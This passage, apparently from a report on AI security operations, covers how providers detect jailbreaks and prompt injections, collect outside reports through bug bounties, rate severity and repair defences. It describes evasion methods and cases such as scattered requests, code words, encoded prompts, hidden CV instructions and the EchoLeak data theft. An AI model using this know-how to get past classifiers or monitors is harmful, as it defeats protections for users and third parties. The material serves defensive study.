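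The provider can add a second, more thorough detector that examines only the flagged conversations. Suppose it catches 90% of attacks and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 86 attacks (0.90 × 95) and 100 false alarms (0.01 × 10,000) remain. Reviewing the remaining conversations takes less than 16 hours, and almost half of them are attacks. However, the provider now misses about 14 attacks instead of 5.

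The detectors' errors may well be correlated. A chemistry student's homework question that triggers one detector may trigger the other for the same reason. If the second detector wrongly confirmed 20% of the false alarms instead of 1%, 2,000 would remain.

This arrangement, called a cascade, also saves money because the expensive detector examines only a small share of the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the cascade that Anthropic developed to stop jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a language model trained as a classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system refuses the request if the final score is too high.

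The classifier reads each answer together with the question. Anthropic's older system checked them separately, and attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text or by having the model answer in code words. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Real traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks found by red-teamers |
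|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two language models | 28% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Final cascade, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours of attacks on the final cascade, nobody found a jailbreak that did this for all eight questions.

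The savings are impressive, and the refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the cascade scoring requests but not blocking any. The evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers found only one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but this does not show that the final cascade is more secure than the cascade of two language models. If the two were equally vulnerable, there would still have been about an even chance of finding one or none in that many attempts.

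Cunningham and colleagues also found that errors are more independent between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. A provider therefore gains more by adding a detector that works differently than by adding another of the same kind. Kramár and colleagues found something similar at Google when they sent a language model the 8% of prompts their probe was least certain about. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error were wide.

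A refusal rate of 0.05% may be acceptable for blocking, because few users will notice it. But it gives an analyst looking for new techniques 5,000 refused requests to review in every 10 million, nearly all of them probably harmless. The most important new techniques may not be among them, because an attack that gets past every detector is not refused.

### Estimating what the detectors miss

An organisation can count false alarms by reviewing its alerts, but it has no list of the attacks it missed. It can estimate how many it missed by planting test attacks in the traffic. If a detector catches 170 of 200 planted attacks, its detection rate is about 85%. If it also catches 85 real attacks, there were probably about 100 in total, so it missed about 15. This estimate holds only if the real attacks resemble the planted ones, so it will usually understate how many attacks using new techniques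 were missed. The error can be very large, as Nasr and colleagues showed when their tuned attacks beat defences that had looked nearly perfect.

Another way is to compare two channels that find attacks separately, such as a detector and reports from users. If the channels find n1 and n2 attacks, and m attacks appear on both lists, the estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose the detector finds 60 attacks, users report 40, and 24 are on both lists. The detector found 24 of the 40 reported attacks, or 60%. If it found 60% of all attacks, there were 100 in total, which matches the formula (60 × 40 / 24). The two lists contain 76 different attacks (60 + 40 − 24), so about 24 escaped both channels. This equals the number on both lists only by coincidence. With numbers this small, chance alone could make the estimated total wrong by about 20 in either direction.

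The formula assumes the channels are independent, meaning an attack found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Often both find the same obvious attacks, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. If there were 100 attacks but 30 were on both lists, the formula would give a total of 80. The organisation would know of 70 attacks and believe it had missed 10, when it had missed 30.

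The estimate can also be too high. If users don't bother to report attacks that the system has already blocked, the overlap might shrink to 12, which would double the estimate to 200. Attacks that neither channel can find do not affect the estimate. If there were another 100 prompt injections that the detector was not built to find and users never noticed, the formula would still give 100.

Even channels that work very differently can miss the same attacks. Piet and colleagues' behaviour-based monitor caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks overall, but only 75% of those their self-labelling detector had missed. If the two were independent, these figures should be about the same. This is weak evidence, because the self-labelling detector missed so few jailbreaks that the 75% must rest on a handful of cases. But it suggests that organisations should usually treat the formula's result as a minimum,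 and should compare the attacks their detectors catch with those found by people who can't see the detectors' alarms.

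## Learning of new techniques from outside researchers and users

When an attack gets past every detector, the organisation usually learns of it from someone outside, such as a user puzzled by an answer or a researcher who has spent weeks trying to break the product. The organisation also has to search forums and papers, because many techniques appear there without anyone reporting them to it.

### Users, forums and papers

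A recruiter can press a feedback button if they notice that the recruitment assistant has ranked a weak candidate first. According to *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), Google prefers this route for complaints about content because the button also captures the model version and the user's context, which its engineers need to diagnose the problem. If the customer has zero data retention, this report may be the only record of the attack that the developer receives.

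Users report only some attacks. Someone who jailbreaks a model on purpose has little reason to report it, and the victim of a prompt injection often gets a normal answer. One participant in NIST's workshops told Rao and colleagues that people are likely to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. A provider that relies on user feedback will hear mostly about bad answers and must then work out which ones involved an attack.

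Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that even experienced AI researchers have trouble working out where to report a flaw, and they think this is partly why so many jailbreaks end up on social media. A provider that watches the places where jailbreaks are posted can learn of a technique without waiting for a report. The website from which Piet and colleagues took jailbreaks also showed which ones were becoming popular. One aim of Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is to give people a single official channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* normally pays nothing for flaws that the security community already knows about, which saves money but doesn't reward people for passing on what they have read.

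### Who accepts reports

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the provider time to fix it before publishing. A bug bounty adds a payment for valid reports. Both practices come from conventional software security, and AI companies have adopted them unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies with substantial AI products. Of these, 36% had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies. Only 8% of companies that develop models lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

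Policies that mention AI put some flaws in scope far more often than others. Unauthorised access to data was in scope in all nine mentions, prompt injection in 10 of 14, and jailbreaks in only 3 of 11. The policies also tended to lag behind academic research and real incidents, so a company that relies on its reporting channel to learn of new kinds of attack may hear of them later than one that reads the research.

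### What four large companies pay for

Anthropic and OpenAI pay most for universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of forbidden questions. In July OpenAI (2026) made its biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward. In March OpenAI (2026) opened a public safety bounty, mainly for flaws in agents. *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, from the news aggregator Briefly, gives the safety bounty's top reward as $7,500. Google has run a separate AI bounty programme since October 2025, with a top reward of $30,000 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

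| Programme | What counts as a valid finding | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | A new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions | $35,000 |
| OpenAI, biology | A universal jailbreak that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge | $50,000 |
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacking an agent in at least half of attempts, or other misuse with plausible and material harm | $7,500 |
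| Google, AI products | Harmful actions by an AI product, theft of sensitive data or of a model, and similar flaws | $30,000 |
| Microsoft, Copilot | A security flaw of at least moderate severity that still works on the latest version | $30,000 |

OpenAI's safety bounty and Google's programme both exclude general jailbreaks, such as those that only make a model use rude language. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's programme also excludes prompt injections, although Google still wants to hear about them. Google does reward reports of harmful actions and data theft, which are typical results of a prompt injection, so it apparently pays for an injection only when it can cause that kind of damage.

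Microsoft rates a prompt injection as critical if it steals another user's data without the victim clicking, and as important if the victim has to click. It normally pays no bounty for an injection that affects only the attacker. The maximum bounty for a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection is $8,000, compared with $30,000 for conventional code injection. If a prompt injection also qualifies under a better-paid category, Microsoft pays the higher amount. Researchers can report harmful content through the same portal, but Microsoft gives it no severity rating and normally pays no bounty for it.

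The companies also differ on what a researcher may publish. Google asks for reasonable notice before publication but does not try to control what researchers disclose: "we buy bugs, not silence" (Brown and Jaycox, 2024, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*). Microsoft applies its general rules on coordinated disclosure. Anthropic requires a non-disclosure agreement, and participants need its permission to reveal any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. OpenAI also requires a non-disclosure agreement for its biology bounty.

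Anthropic has good reason to require secrecy about jailbreaks that release dangerous biological information. But techniques transfer between models, so a participant who breaks Claude may also have found a way to break a competitor's model, and the agreement bars them from telling the competitor without Anthropic's consent. The agreement would be easier to defend if it allowed confidential warnings to other affected providers.

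### What bounties have found

The best-documented AI bounty tested a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic estimates that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months. To win the reward, which VentureBeat put at $15,000, a participant had to get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did.

In February 2025 Anthropic put a demonstration version online for a week. HackerOne, which ran the challenge with Anthropic, reports in *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 researchers took part, with more than 300,000 chat interactions. Four teams earned $55,000 in total for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks. The results show that an unclaimed bounty is weak evidence that a defence is secure. They do not show that the defence had become weaker,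 because the second test had nearly twice as many participants as the first and a different set-up.

Neither test used the safeguards that protected customers at the time, but Anthropic's current programme uses the live classifiers. Participants get free access to a copy of the company's most advanced model and can submit a jailbreak at any time. The programme's public description omits the number of participants, hours and successful attacks, so outsiders can't use it to judge how well the live safeguards resist attacks.

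In the first year after Google extended its rewards to generative AI in its live products, it received more than 140 reports, of which about one in six led to a repair or other mitigation. It paid just over $50,000, or roughly $360 per report. According to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*, researchers at an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 filed just over 70 reports and earned more than $400,000, or about $5,700 per report. Higher rewards may explain some of the difference, but the gap suggests that a few days with invited specialists can turn up more serious flaws than a year of open submissions.

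Red-teaming a released product once is not enough, because a flaw can disappear and return as engineers adjust the model. Brown and Jaycox describe this happening at Google. OpenAI can call repeatedly on a network of vetted outside red-teamers, but CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that some contribute as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI also chooses what they test, so they are less likely than independent researchers to find a problem OpenAI has not thought of.

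### Why AI flaws fit security disclosure badly

Security teams expect a reported flaw to work the same way every time they test it, but an attack on a language model may not. Brown and Jaycox explain that even with a well-written report and a clear video, Google's staff may be unable to tell whether the report is wrong, they have made a mistake themselves, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, someone who tries 20 times has an 82% chance of never seeing the attack work, and would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once.

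OpenAI's requirement that a prompt injection work at least half the time spares its staff much of this effort, but it excludes some dangerous attacks. If 1,000 agents read a page containing an injection that works 30% of the time, it would hijack about 300 of them.

A developer who receives a report needs to know the model's version and whether the reporter used a website, an API or another company's product. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that most ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Microsoft addresses this for Copilot by having researchers type a short command to get the conversation's identification number and include it in the report.

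An AI flaw may affect many companies, whereas a flaw in conventional software often belongs to one. A researcher who wants to warn them all has to fill in a different form for each. Longpre and colleagues examined forms with between 7 and 53 fields, and found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors. The researcher also may not know which company is responsible for the flaw. Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models to OpenAI, but someone who has hijacked Copilot from outside often can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in Microsoft's software around it.

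It is also often unclear whether a harmful answer is a security matter. Google originally excluded jailbreaks partly because they typically affect only the user's own session, so there is no victim in the usual sense. Piao and colleagues found that eight companies excluded AI flaws for lack of demonstrable impact and seven because the model was behaving as expected. Google's staff also found it hard to decide whether two differently worded jailbreaks were the same flaw, which matters because its programme pays only the first person to report one.

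These are fair reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but companies still have good reason to read the reports. A jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon can harm people who took no part in the conversation. Most of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined concerned harmful or misleading content, and companies' policies are least consistent about accepting reports of such content.

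### A standard report and a safe harbour

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers and a shared system for distributing the reports. It argues that AI has no central body to receive reports and no infrastructure for a joint response to a serious flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends the same measures and describes a possible distribution system, in which a coordination centre labels each report and organisations subscribe to the labels that concern them. For example, Meta could receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model, and a government agency could receive every report with consequences for cybersecurity.

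FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, is a working tool for the first and last parts of this plan:

1. The reporter answers three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the tool stops the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime.
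2. The form shows only the questions relevant to that kind of flaw. Six answers are compulsory, and a detailed report can have up to 30.
3. The tool produces a report in a format that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the affected model.
4. The reporter downloads the report or sends it to any of several dozen developers, agencies and databases.

Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, and security researchers tried early versions of the tool on real flaws they had found. Nobody has yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

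The legal part of the plan is a safe harbour, which HackerOne defines as an organisation's statement that it authorises good-faith research and will not take legal action over it. Researchers want this because companies' terms of service may forbid the tests that reveal flaws. Stanford HAI reports that leading companies' terms barred researchers from jailbreaking their models, even to assess threats to national security. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour. The US Justice Department promised in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop that the promise does not necessarily cover all AI research.

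In January HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI that its customers can adopt. Companies that adopt it promise not to sue researchers over authorised work, to grant them limited exemptions from their terms of service, and to support them if someone else brings a claim over that work. The promise covers only systems that the company owns or controls, so someone who tests an agent connected to another company's email service may still need the email provider's permission. Adoption is voluntary. The EU's Code of Practice for the most capable models also protects some outside evaluators.

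### Objections to wider reporting

Easier reporting will probably bring in more bad reports, and if reports are widely distributed, many companies may each spend time checking the same mistaken one. Google's experience is mildly reassuring, because a similar share of reports led to a repair in its AI bounty as in its other bounties. But Google had kept the scope narrow, whereas FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw. FLARE-AI's structured questions should help staff sort the reports, though people can still fill in the form badly.

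A more serious worry is that attackers can learn from reports. A provider may never be able to block every variant of a jailbreak, so waiting for a complete repair before publishing could mean never publishing. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unrepaired flaws would be a target for thieves. FLARE-AI therefore does not store reports centrally and lets the reporter choose who receives them. Any recipient could still leak a report, so a working attack should go only to organisations that can act on it.

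Companies may also fear that a safe harbour would protect attackers who pose as researchers. They can reduce this risk by attaching conditions to it. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy, for instance, researchers may do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists, and may not take or delete data. Such conditions suit research on breaking into computer systems better than research on jailbreaks, since a researcher may need to send hundreds of harmful requests to show that a jailbreak is universal.

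A report of a flaw creates evidence that the company knew about it, which could count against the company in court. No standard form or safe harbour removes that risk. Refusing reports does not remove it either, because the researcher can still publish the flaw, along with proof that the company refused the report.

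## Confirming a new technique and judging how serious it is

A report or alert may turn out to describe a new technique, an old one or a mistake. Security teams use the term triage for confirming that an attack works, finding out how widely it applies and deciding how urgently it needs a repair. If they underrate an attack, it may go on harming people, and if they overrate it, the provider may block useful work or withdraw a product.

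### Where ordinary incident response falls short

NIST's guide to handling security incidents is SP 800-61, whose third revision came out in April 2025. It organizes the work under the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify and protect for preparation, and detect, respond and recover for the incident itself. AI providers also need to take the response steps it describes, which are to check that a report is genuine, estimate the size of the incident, set its priority and preserve evidence in a form that others can trust.

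But the guide mainly concerns events that endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, such as the theft of a database. A jailbreak may not endanger any of these. The user has a valid account, the computers work normally, and the harm lies in what the model tells the user. A security team can contain an infected laptop by disconnecting it, but one model serves all its users, so the provider has to block a class of requests or take the model offline for everyone. Restoring a backup, a common way to recover from malicious software, brings back a model with the same flaw.

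The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, adapted the NIST process in its *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025). It advises defenders to collect prompts, tool calls and changes to an agent's memory as well as ordinary security logs. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends a standing process for the US government to receive reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, test the attack on other companies' models, rate its severity and decide what to disclose. A provider can follow these steps in much the same order.

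### From a report to a decision

Evidence can disappear quickly, so staff should save it first. If a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and a recruiter complains about a strange ranking on day 28, staff have two days to copy the CV as the model read it, the ranking, the tool calls, the detector scores and the version numbers. They also need to keep a working copy of that version of the model and its safeguards, because an update might stop the attack without anyone learning why. A saved jailbreak is itself dangerous, so only people working on the case should be able to open it.

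The team then runs the same input many times, with and without the suspected attack. Suppose a weak candidate comes first in 6 of 40 runs when her CV contains a hidden instruction, and never when the team deletes it. The attack very probably works, but with only 40 runs, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%. With a jailbreak, someone who knows the subject also has to check the answers, because a model can comply with a request and still give a wrong answer.

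Next, the team varies the attack by rewording it, translating it, spreading it over several messages and attaching it to other requests. This shows how much the technique unlocks and what a fix must block. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested closed models for Cisco with single messages and with longer conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently. An attack can also be extended after the first report, so an early severity rating may be too low within days. According to CNAS, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

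There are two reasons to try the attack on other models and products. If it works on them, their providers may need a warning. And if a weaker model gives the same help without a jailbreak, the technique adds little to what an attacker could already do.

The team also searches the logs for earlier use of the technique. A search for the exact words will find copies, and a search for texts with similar embeddings can find reworded versions. If the oldest logs are gone, finding nothing is only weak evidence that the technique wasn't used before.

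The organisation can then rate the technique and name one person to own the case, with a deadline and the authority to change the defence. Giving one person that role is difficult when several companies share a product. In the recruitment example, the application provider can mark text from CVs as untrusted, but only the model's developer can train the model to ignore instructions in it. Without a named owner, each company may wait for the other to act. The owner also has to check whether the law requires a report to the authorities, because the technical rating does not determine this.

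### A dispute over one jailbreak

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a prompting technique that got past these safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

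Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could produce the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company concluded that the technique exposed none of the exceptional hacking abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks more coding requests that are harmless. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

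Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report but weaker evidence about the technique, because a prompt that gets a model to find easy flaws in one program might also get it to find hard ones in another. Anthropic also had a strong commercial interest in a low rating. CNAS wrote on 26 June that the severity was still contested. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* had described a narrow potential jailbreak for which the company had received only verbal evidence, while officials stressed the credibility of the partner who reported it. Anthropic and the officials had no common scale for comparing their judgements.

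### What makes a technique severe

Security teams commonly rate software flaws from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). After the dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level should be several times as serious as the one below. CNAS proposed its own set of factors for government use.

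| Factor | Anthropic's draft scale | CNAS's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Harm beyond what is already possible | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| Reliability | Part of ease of weaponization | No separate factor |
| Breadth of requests unlocked | Breadth of capability gain | Universality |
| Skill and cost needed | Ease of weaponization and discoverability | Diffusion |
| Works in long conversations or agents' tasks | No separate factor | Depth |
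| Evidence of real use | Affects the response but is not a scored factor | No separate factor |
| Ease of repair | A difficult repair can raise the final level | No separate factor |

On Anthropic's scale, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 whatever its other scores. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before then, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been severe. The same jailbreak would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner finds the flaw. An assessor therefore needs to know what other tools can do at the time of the rating.

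Reliability matters less when attempts are cheap. If a jailbreak works once in 50 tries and each try costs 10 cents, an attacker will spend $5 on average for each success. Low reliability gives more protection if failures get accounts banned, or if the attacker cannot tell good answers from bad ones. In the second case, Anthropic lowers the capability score because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

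A broad technique is more dangerous than a narrow one partly because most serious harm takes several steps. A jailbreak that only helps someone find a vulnerability leaves them to write the attack and avoid detection themselves.

The skill and money an attacker needs can differ greatly between models. FAR.AI, a research organisation, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for less than $300, while no universal jailbreak was found for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Even the higher sum would not stop a well-funded group. It also covers only finding a jailbreak, and someone who copies a published one may pay almost nothing. Anthropic therefore scores discoverability separately, giving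 the highest score to a public technique and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A leak can suddenly raise the total severity score, so the owner of the case has to keep the rating up to date.

Evidence that attackers are using a technique should make a response more urgent, but it is a poor guide to how much damage the technique could do. Software security partly separates use from potential damage. A system called EPSS estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* lists it among the systems that designers of jailbreak scales can learn from. Anthropic plans to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to cripple a power grid.

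Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Jailbreaks they can't fix deserve a higher severity rating, because users will stay exposed for longer.

Anthropic adds the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. Assessors can raise that level, for instance if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. That rule is sensible for a company that rates attacks on its own product, although the company still chooses the four scores. Anthropic's worked examples show how its staff would score a case, but not whether two independent teams would agree.

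*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes another scale, used by 0DIN, which runs a bounty programme for AI flaws. It gives a score from 0 to 10 based on how much prohibited content the model produces in tests on subjects such as illegal drugs and chemical threats. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system that, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These factors are similar to Anthropic's, so developers may be converging on one approach.

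### Why a bypass of a stronger model may matter more

The harm a jailbreak enables also depends on how well the model works while jailbroken. Earlier research found that complicated jailbreaks can make a model much worse at its task, a loss researchers call the jailbreak tax. If the tax were always high, providers could treat many successful jailbreaks as minor. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, a study done at Anthropic, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether it is.

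The researchers collected 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced red-teamers. Nineteen disguise the request in some kind of code, and the others use methods such as role-play. They applied the jailbreaks to multiple-choice questions from five biology tests and gave the questions to five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They also ran Opus 4.6 with its reasoning set to the maximum. Because the questions were harmless, each model would also answer them without a jailbreak, which provided a normal score for comparison. For each jailbreak and test, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

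They measured the tax as a share of the normal score:

relative loss = (normal score − jailbroken score) / normal score

On average, jailbroken Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its score (20.4 percentage points), and jailbroken Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7% (7.1 points). On every test, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. One reason is that stronger models can decode disguised questions that weaker ones misread.

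A stronger model is thus more useful to an attacker to begin with, and it loses a smaller share of its capability when jailbroken. A low severity rating can therefore become outdated as models improve. If a jailbreak seemed minor because an older model garbled its answers, the provider should test it again on each more capable model.

The most worrying result is that Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute, reduced the performance of Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning by only 2%. Zhu and colleagues also tried the attack with 25 harmful biology prompts on the three models that Anthropic protects with its Constitutional Classifiers. Depending on the model, 92% to 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier. Versions that evaded the classifier better did not reduce the model's performance any further, so providers can't count on stronger defences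 to force attackers into jailbreaks that make the model less capable.

Jailbreaks still reduce models' performance on some kinds of work. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that required the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that mostly required recall. In a preliminary experiment with an agentic task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual safety training by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore give attackers fuller access to a model's knowledge than to its ability to carry out a long project.

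The study covers one company's models, and most of its jailbreaks do not get past current production classifiers. Zhu and colleagues also assume that performance losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. They recommend that providers assume there is no jailbreak tax unless they have tested the particular model, jailbreak and task. That seems right, since testing takes little effort compared with the harm that could result from underrating a jailbreak that helps someone make a weapon.

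### EchoLeak, from report to publication

Jailbreak scales do not suit every attack. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's emails and files. It could have let an outsider extract sensitive data by prompt injection, without the user clicking on anything. The attacker would have gained the victim's information rather than forbidden help from a model, so the ordinary CVSS scale worked well. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports a score of 9.3 out of 10, in the critical range.

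Aim Security, which discovered the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. According to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*, Microsoft first tried to block the attack's routes through each affected application. This failed because the assistant behaved unpredictably and offered too many routes. Microsoft had a quick fix ready by April but delayed its release after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft resolved the flaw on its own servers in May. The flaw became public in June as CVE-2025-32711 (SiliconANGLE, 11 June 2025).

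TechSpot reports that a full repair took nearly five months, which Aim Security's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind. One outside specialist told SiliconANGLE that Microsoft and the researchers seemed to have handled the case well. Both views are reasonable, because the dates do not show how much of that time Microsoft spent confirming the report and how much it spent repairing the flaw. Still, a critical flaw can stay open for months even when the provider has a private report and controls the whole product. The vulnerability database GCVE lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service, so Microsoft could repair it for everyone at once, and customers did not cause the delay by failing to install an update.

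The delay did not necessarily harm anyone. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks, although outsiders cannot check this without Microsoft's logs. This one case is also not enough to estimate how long such repairs usually take, especially as EchoLeak was the first known attack of its kind on a major AI assistant. Some of the delay may have protected customers. If Aim Security had published in April, when the quick fix was ready, attackers could have looked for the vulnerabilities that Microsoft's engineers found only in May.

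## Repairing defences while the system is running

Once a provider has confirmed a new technique, it can often block the most harmful uses within hours and deploy a better defence over the following days or weeks. Customers keep using the system in the meantime, so a hasty repair can break things that used to work.

### The range of repairs

| Response | Time needed | What it stops | Side effects |
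|---|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Minutes | Attackers the provider has already identified | Some innocent customers lose access |
| Add a filter rule | Hours | Inputs with the same wording or format | Harmless text that matches the rule fails too |
| Change the system instructions | Hours to a day | Attacks on one product, if the model obeys | Ordinary answers may change |
| Restrict a tool | Hours to days | Any attack that needs the tool | Users lose a function |
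| Retrain a detector | Often 1 to 10 days | Variants of the technique, wherever the detector runs | More false positives |
| Retrain the model | Days to months | Attacks on every product that adopts the new version | Other behaviour may change |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes, but its return may take weeks | Everything | Everyone loses the service |

The figure for detectors comes from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), and the other times are rough estimates. Withdrawal comes last because it disrupts users the most. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 in June, its customers went without the model for 19 days.

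Blocking accounts works best against people who jailbreak a model from their own account. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute spent months looking for universal jailbreaks of OpenAI's biological safeguards, while OpenAI fixed the weaknesses the institute found. By the end, developing such a jailbreak triggered so many alerts that an ordinary user would probably have been banned before finishing one. The testers could continue only because OpenAI had switched off bans for them. Blocking accounts does little against prompt injection, because the account usually belongs to the victim.

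OpenAI can also restrict an account instead of banning it. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained this model with a second, stricter boundary for cybersecurity requests and applies it to accounts it considers higher risk. For these accounts, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. A customer whom OpenAI wrongly flags loses some help but keeps the account.

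The recruitment assistant illustrates the next three responses. If many applicants start hiding the same line in their CVs, the application provider can add a filter rule that rejects any CV containing it. Applicants can evade the rule by rewording the line, and the rule will also reject a security specialist who quotes the line in a list of publications. The provider can also change the system instructions, the standing text that the model reads before each task, to explain that a CV never contains commands. This covers reworded lines too, provided the model follows the provider's text over the applicant's. Finally, the provider can stop the assistant from booking interviews until a recruiter approves them. The ranking may still be wrong, but the assistant can no longer act on it alone, however the applicant words the attack.

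Changing the instructions can have a large effect on some models and very little on others. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, and counted unwanted outcomes such as unauthorised payments and leaked data. A written policy on when to ask for the user's approval cut the rate of these outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer GPT-6 Astra. No attacker was trying to override the policy in these tests, so the policy might help less against prompt injection.

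Some repairs are ordinary software engineering. In July 2025 CAISI found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer, and combined them with a prompt injection. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an outsider take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, whereas Microsoft needed months for EchoLeak. The location of the flaws probably explains much of the difference. Engineers can stop a combined attack by correcting one faulty piece of code, but they can't correct a model's reading of untrusted text in the same way.

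Anthropic chooses among its options based on whether the jailbreak is public, how well it works, what each repair would cost, and how much the repair would disrupt legitimate users. The EU AI Act can also restrict the choice by limiting how far a provider may alter a high-risk system after a serious incident.

### Training a detector on a few examples

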